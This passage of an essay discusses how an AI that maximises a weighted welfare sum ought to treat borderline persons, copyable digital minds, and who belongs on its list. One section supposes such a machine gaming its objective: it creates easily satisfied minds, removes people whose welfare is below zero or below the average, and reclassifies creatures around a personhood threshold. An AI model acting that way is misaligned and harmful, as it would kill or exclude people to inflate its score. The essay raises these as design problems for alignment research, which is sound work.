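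Compromising between the sharpenings doesn't work well. Suppose Option C lies halfway between A and B, with 6 units for each clear person and half a unit for each borderline case. It scores 600 if none of the borderline cases is a person and 5,600 if all are, so it loses to A on the first sharpening and to B on the second. Williams makes a similar point about belief in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*. If one sharpening requires complete confidence in a claim and another requires half confidence, three-quarters confidence is wrong on both. A designer who mainly wanted to avoid a very large loss would do better with Option B, which can lose by at most 800 units.

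The welfare figures can matter as much as the weights. Suppose the 100 people currently value Option A at 10 units each, but would value it at 1 unit after reflection. If the values they would hold after reflection are the ones that count, A scores 100 and B wins even if the borderline cases get zero weight.

### Counting families and selves

The weight at which the options tie also depends on which units we count. For example, if the 100 clear persons form 25 families of four, we could add each family to the list as an extra member that does as well as the people in it. We could also replace each person with two selves.

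| Members among the 100 people | V(A) | V(B), leaving out borderline cases | Weight at which A and B tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person | 1,000 | 200 | 0.08 |
| Each person and each family | 1,250 | 250 | 0.10 |
| Two selves per person, each with full weight | 2,000 | 400 | 0.16 |
| Two selves who share one person's weight but disagree | 600 | 300 | 0.03 |

If a borderline case has a weight of 0.09, adding the families changes the choice from B to A, although nobody's welfare has changed. This double counting makes it hard to defend giving groups their own weight.

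Making two selves share one person's weight prevents this inflation, but the result still depends on what each self wants. In the last row, one self gets 10 units from A and 2 from B, while the other gets 2 from A and 4 from B. The tie point falls to a 0.03 probability of personhood, so 5 per cent is now enough to favour Option B.

### Minds that can be copied

Most vague words cause little trouble because they have few borderline cases or because little depends on them. If a hotel gives children a discount and one guest is a borderline child, the hotel can lose only a few pounds. In the example, the clear persons lose 800 units under Option B, so it wins whenever the number of borderline cases multiplied by their weight exceeds 800. That requires more than 16,000 cases at a weight of 0.05, and more than 800,000 at 0.001. Even a tiny weight can therefore determine which option wins if the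 borderline cases are numerous or someone can make more of them.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers machine minds with experiences and desires. Given enough hardware, anyone could copy such a mind exactly and quickly. Suppose each digital mind counts for 0.001, and the population starts at one and doubles every day. If Option B gives each copy 1 unit, then after 20 days there will be enough copies to make it the better choice.

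Digital minds might also need few resources. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life, so a machine using a weighted sum would prefer the digital minds if it gave a month of digital life more than 1/120 of the weight of a month of human life. Designers could also give digital minds preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist or that someone press a particular red button once.

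*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper conflates a single mind that gains more from resources than any human could with a large population that outweighs humans collectively. In the formula, the single mind has a very high uᵢ, while the large population adds members to the list. Capping each member's contribution would limit the single mind's influence on the total, but not that of a million ordinary copies.

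Shulman and Bostrom also note that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the original. A million copies would add either a million members to the list or none. Counting them all as one person is easier to accept while they are identical than after ten years in different jobs.

### Why a machine might change the membership

A machine that maximises a weighted sum has reason to change who is on the list if that is an easier way to raise the total than helping the existing members. It could do so in several ways:

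- Creating members: it could build minds that want someone to press the red button, and then press it.
- Removing members: it could raise the total by getting rid of anyone whose welfare is below zero. If the target is average welfare, it could get rid of anyone below the average. Under Option B, with everyone counting fully, the average is about 1.01 units. Without the 10,000 borderline cases, it would be 2.
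- Reclassifying members: if persons must be self-aware, it could keep expensive creatures just below the threshold and raise easily pleased ones just above it.

Fixing the definition of "person" in advance would stop the machine from gaining by changing what the word means, but the machine could still change the world to suit the definition. A test that agrees with human judgment about every creature alive today might misclassify creatures that the machine designed to pass it using as few resources as possible.

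### Fixing the list

The most direct remedy is to list the members by name. The machine then gains nothing by creating new minds, but it will ignore a child born tomorrow. If the list contains only the 100 clear persons and the borderline cases turn out to be persons, the machine loses 9,200 units by choosing Option A. If the list includes the borderline cases and they turn out not to be persons, it loses only 800 by choosing Option B.

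*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a list of whose wishes count that can change later. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and would act where those wishes agreed. The list would start with the billions of people alive today, and the majority of their improved wishes would then decide whether to give chimpanzees a say.

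Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the proposal, defends starting with living humans. It argues that including all mammals might build in a mistake, since animals with improved minds might outvote humans and choose something terrible. People who care about animals could use their own influence to protect them. If 10 of the 100 clear persons in the example each valued Option B at 90 extra units for the sake of the borderline cases, those 900 units would outweigh the 800 that the group would otherwise lose. The borderline cases would have no protection if nobody cared about them.

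Arbital also argues that "people who are still alive" is an obvious line for everyone now involved in politics to agree on. A reader replies that others could just as well propose everyone who has ever lived, or weights based on people's current influence. The reader is right that the line isn't uniquely obvious, but living people have a practical advantage because they can object if designers leave them out. The line isn't sharp either, since Arbital would include people in frozen storage if reviving them is possible.

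Yudkowsky accepts that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent, but he declines to prevent this with a list of rights because he expects he would get some of them wrong. He also accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different final results. Designers who tried one definition after another until they liked the outcome would be gerrymandering, and he would allow them about three tries. Choosing freely among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, compared with 4 bits for sixteen outcomes.

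In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley proposes a different rule, that only evolved beings have moral weight. Humans count, dogs and cats count to some extent, and AI systems that people construct don't count at all, whether or not they are conscious. Dearnaley argues that we have to cooperate with evolved creatures because they look after their own interests, whereas we can build an AI that cares only about ours.

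This would remove the incentive to construct easily pleased minds. But a human mind copied into a computer would still count, because evolution produced its motives. Dearnaley leaves open how to count several copies of it. The rule also conflicts with a principle Shulman and Bostrom discuss, that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status however they came to exist. Dearnaley could reply that a well-aligned AI would differ from a human because it wouldn't value its own survival, but that doesn't cover a mind that engineers built from scratch to work exactly like a human's.

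### Limiting the weight of disputed members

Designers could instead cap the combined weight of all disputed members. If the cap equals 500 clear persons, Option B can score at most 700, however many minds someone creates. But any cap below 800 settles the choice in favour of A in advance. If the 10,000 borderline cases are persons, each counts for only a twentieth of what it should, and each new arrival reduces that fraction further. The machine could also raise its total by removing the disputed members who were hardest to please, because their weight would pass to the others.

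Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on reproduction. They argue that if humans could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, we would probably introduce quotas or require parents to set aside money for each child. If people could duplicate themselves, we might make them share their vote with their copies. Similar rules for digital minds would then be easier to defend as fair. Sharing a vote stops people from winning elections by copying themselves, but it seems unfair to copies who have become different people, since identical twins each get a full vote.

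They also consider reserving 0.01 per cent of resources for humans and giving the rest to digital minds that benefit far more from resources. Someone who cares only about total welfare should find this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. If digital minds create enormous wealth, humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything themselves. The harder problem is making the arrangement last when one side is much more numerous and powerful than the other.

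### Acting only where the sharpenings agree

A more cautious machine would act only if every sharpening favoured the action. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* develops a related rule for people who can't settle on one probability. An action is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every probability they consider reasonable. If the reasonable probabilities of personhood run from 1 to 5 per cent, Option B scores between 300 and 700, and the machine can choose A. If they run from 1 to 20 per cent, B scores between 300 and 2,200, and neither option is determinately permissible.

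One advantage of requiring agreement among sharpenings is that the machine has no reason to spend resources on creating borderline minds, because on some sharpenings they are worth nothing. It also can't destroy existing ones to save resources, because on other sharpenings they are persons. If it instead settled on one sharpening and stuck to it, as Williams advises for decisions that can't wait, it might choose one on which every new copy counted in full.

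The rule's drawback is that the machine often can't decide. If it then leaves things as they are, it favors whoever benefits from the current arrangement in every disputed case. The rule also becomes less useful as designers accept more sharpenings, because a single unusual one can block an action.

### Protecting boundaries

The machine could also respect boundaries instead of adding up welfare, which roughly means leaving people's bodies and minds alone unless they agree to its influence. A rule against harming the borderline cases doesn't require anyone to give up 8 units for them, so designers could protect many more beings than they could serve. Creating new minds would only add more boundaries for the machine to respect.

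But if neither option crosses a boundary, the rule doesn't help the machine choose between A and B. It also forbids some things that most people want, such as vaccinating a baby, who can't consent. Yudkowsky once favoured ruling out even the slightest effect on people without their consent, but came to think that this would remove much of what makes us human. He points out that a six-month-old has no plan to become an adult, so a machine that followed only the infant's own wishes might stop the infant from growing up.

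### Asking people who counts as a person

Letting the clear persons vote on whether to include the borderline cases would avoid leaving the decision to a few designers, but someone still has to choose the voters, and each possible electorate could vote to keep its own membership. Suppose the 100 clear persons vote 60 to 40 against inclusion. If the 10,000 borderline cases could vote too, and all voted to include themselves, the result would be 10,040 to 60 in favour.

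Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller (2020) explains that a democracy needs a rule about who may vote before it can hold its first vote. If another democratic body chooses the rule, someone must first decide who belongs to that body, and so on. One proposed solution is to include everyone whose interests the decision affects, but this can't settle whether an embryo has interests. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) argues that democracy is only one possible answer to the question of who should decide, so no single principle of this kind works everywhere.

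Another approach is to combine everyone's opinions about who belongs. Kasher and Rubinstein study this problem in *On the Question "Who is a J?"* for any group J, such as a nation or a profession. Suppose three people agree that some of them belong and some don't. The first lists persons 1 and 2, the second lists 1 and 3, and the third lists 2 and 3. Each person appears on two lists, so a majority vote includes all three, although all three agreed that someone should be left out.

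No voting rule completely avoids this kind of difficulty. Suppose every list, including the final one, must include someone and exclude someone. Kasher and Rubinstein report that the only rules that follow unanimous opinions and decide each candidate's membership solely from opinions about that candidate are those in which one individual's opinion always decides. Saporiti (2011) gives a direct proof in *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem*.

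Kasher's own procedure drops the requirement to judge each candidate separately. It starts with a list of the people whom everyone accepts, adds anyone whom someone on the list accepts, and repeats this until the list stops growing. In the example, if everyone accepts the 100 clear persons, one clear person who accepts all 10,000 borderline cases is enough to let them in. Kasher and Rubinstein acknowledge that starting with the people everyone accepts, rather than, say, those who consider themselves members, is difficult to justify.

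Such a procedure is also open to manipulation. Suppose everyone accepts Ada, Ada accepts Bea, and Bea accepts Cleo, so all three are members. If Dov arrives and accepts only himself, nobody is accepted by everyone any more, and the list is empty. Removing Dov restores it. Yang and Dimitrov (2016) proved in *How hard is it to control a group?* that finding whom to remove to get chosen people onto the list is computationally easy, while finding whom to add can be hard. That hardness gives limited protection, because a hard problem can still have many easy cases. *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification* (2022) also considers attackers who want to keep particular people out or to determine the exact list.

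Yang and Dimitrov showed that if everyone who claims to be a member counts as one, adding, removing or dividing voters can't turn an existing non-member into a member. But a machine could still create 10,000 programs that each claimed to be a person, and a newborn wouldn't count under this rule because it can't claim anything.

Part of the circularity disappears if we separate the people who vote from those whose welfare counts. Miller points out that job applicants have a right to fair consideration but not to a seat on the selection committee. Likewise, newborns' welfare could count even if they have no vote on whose welfare counts. The voters could be the adults who understand the question. Societies agree much more about who belongs to that group than about who is a person. This electorate would include enslaved adults as well as slaveholders, but infants and animals would still depend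 on the voters' goodwill.

This solution is harder to apply to AI systems that can understand the question. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be acceptable to design new minds to agree to special privileges for humans. Designers could just as easily make minds that voted for their own inclusion, so neither kind of vote would be much evidence about who should count. While the question remains open, a machine could at least keep the existing borderline cases alive. This might take far fewer than the 800 units needed to serve them, and it would let later voters correct a mistake.
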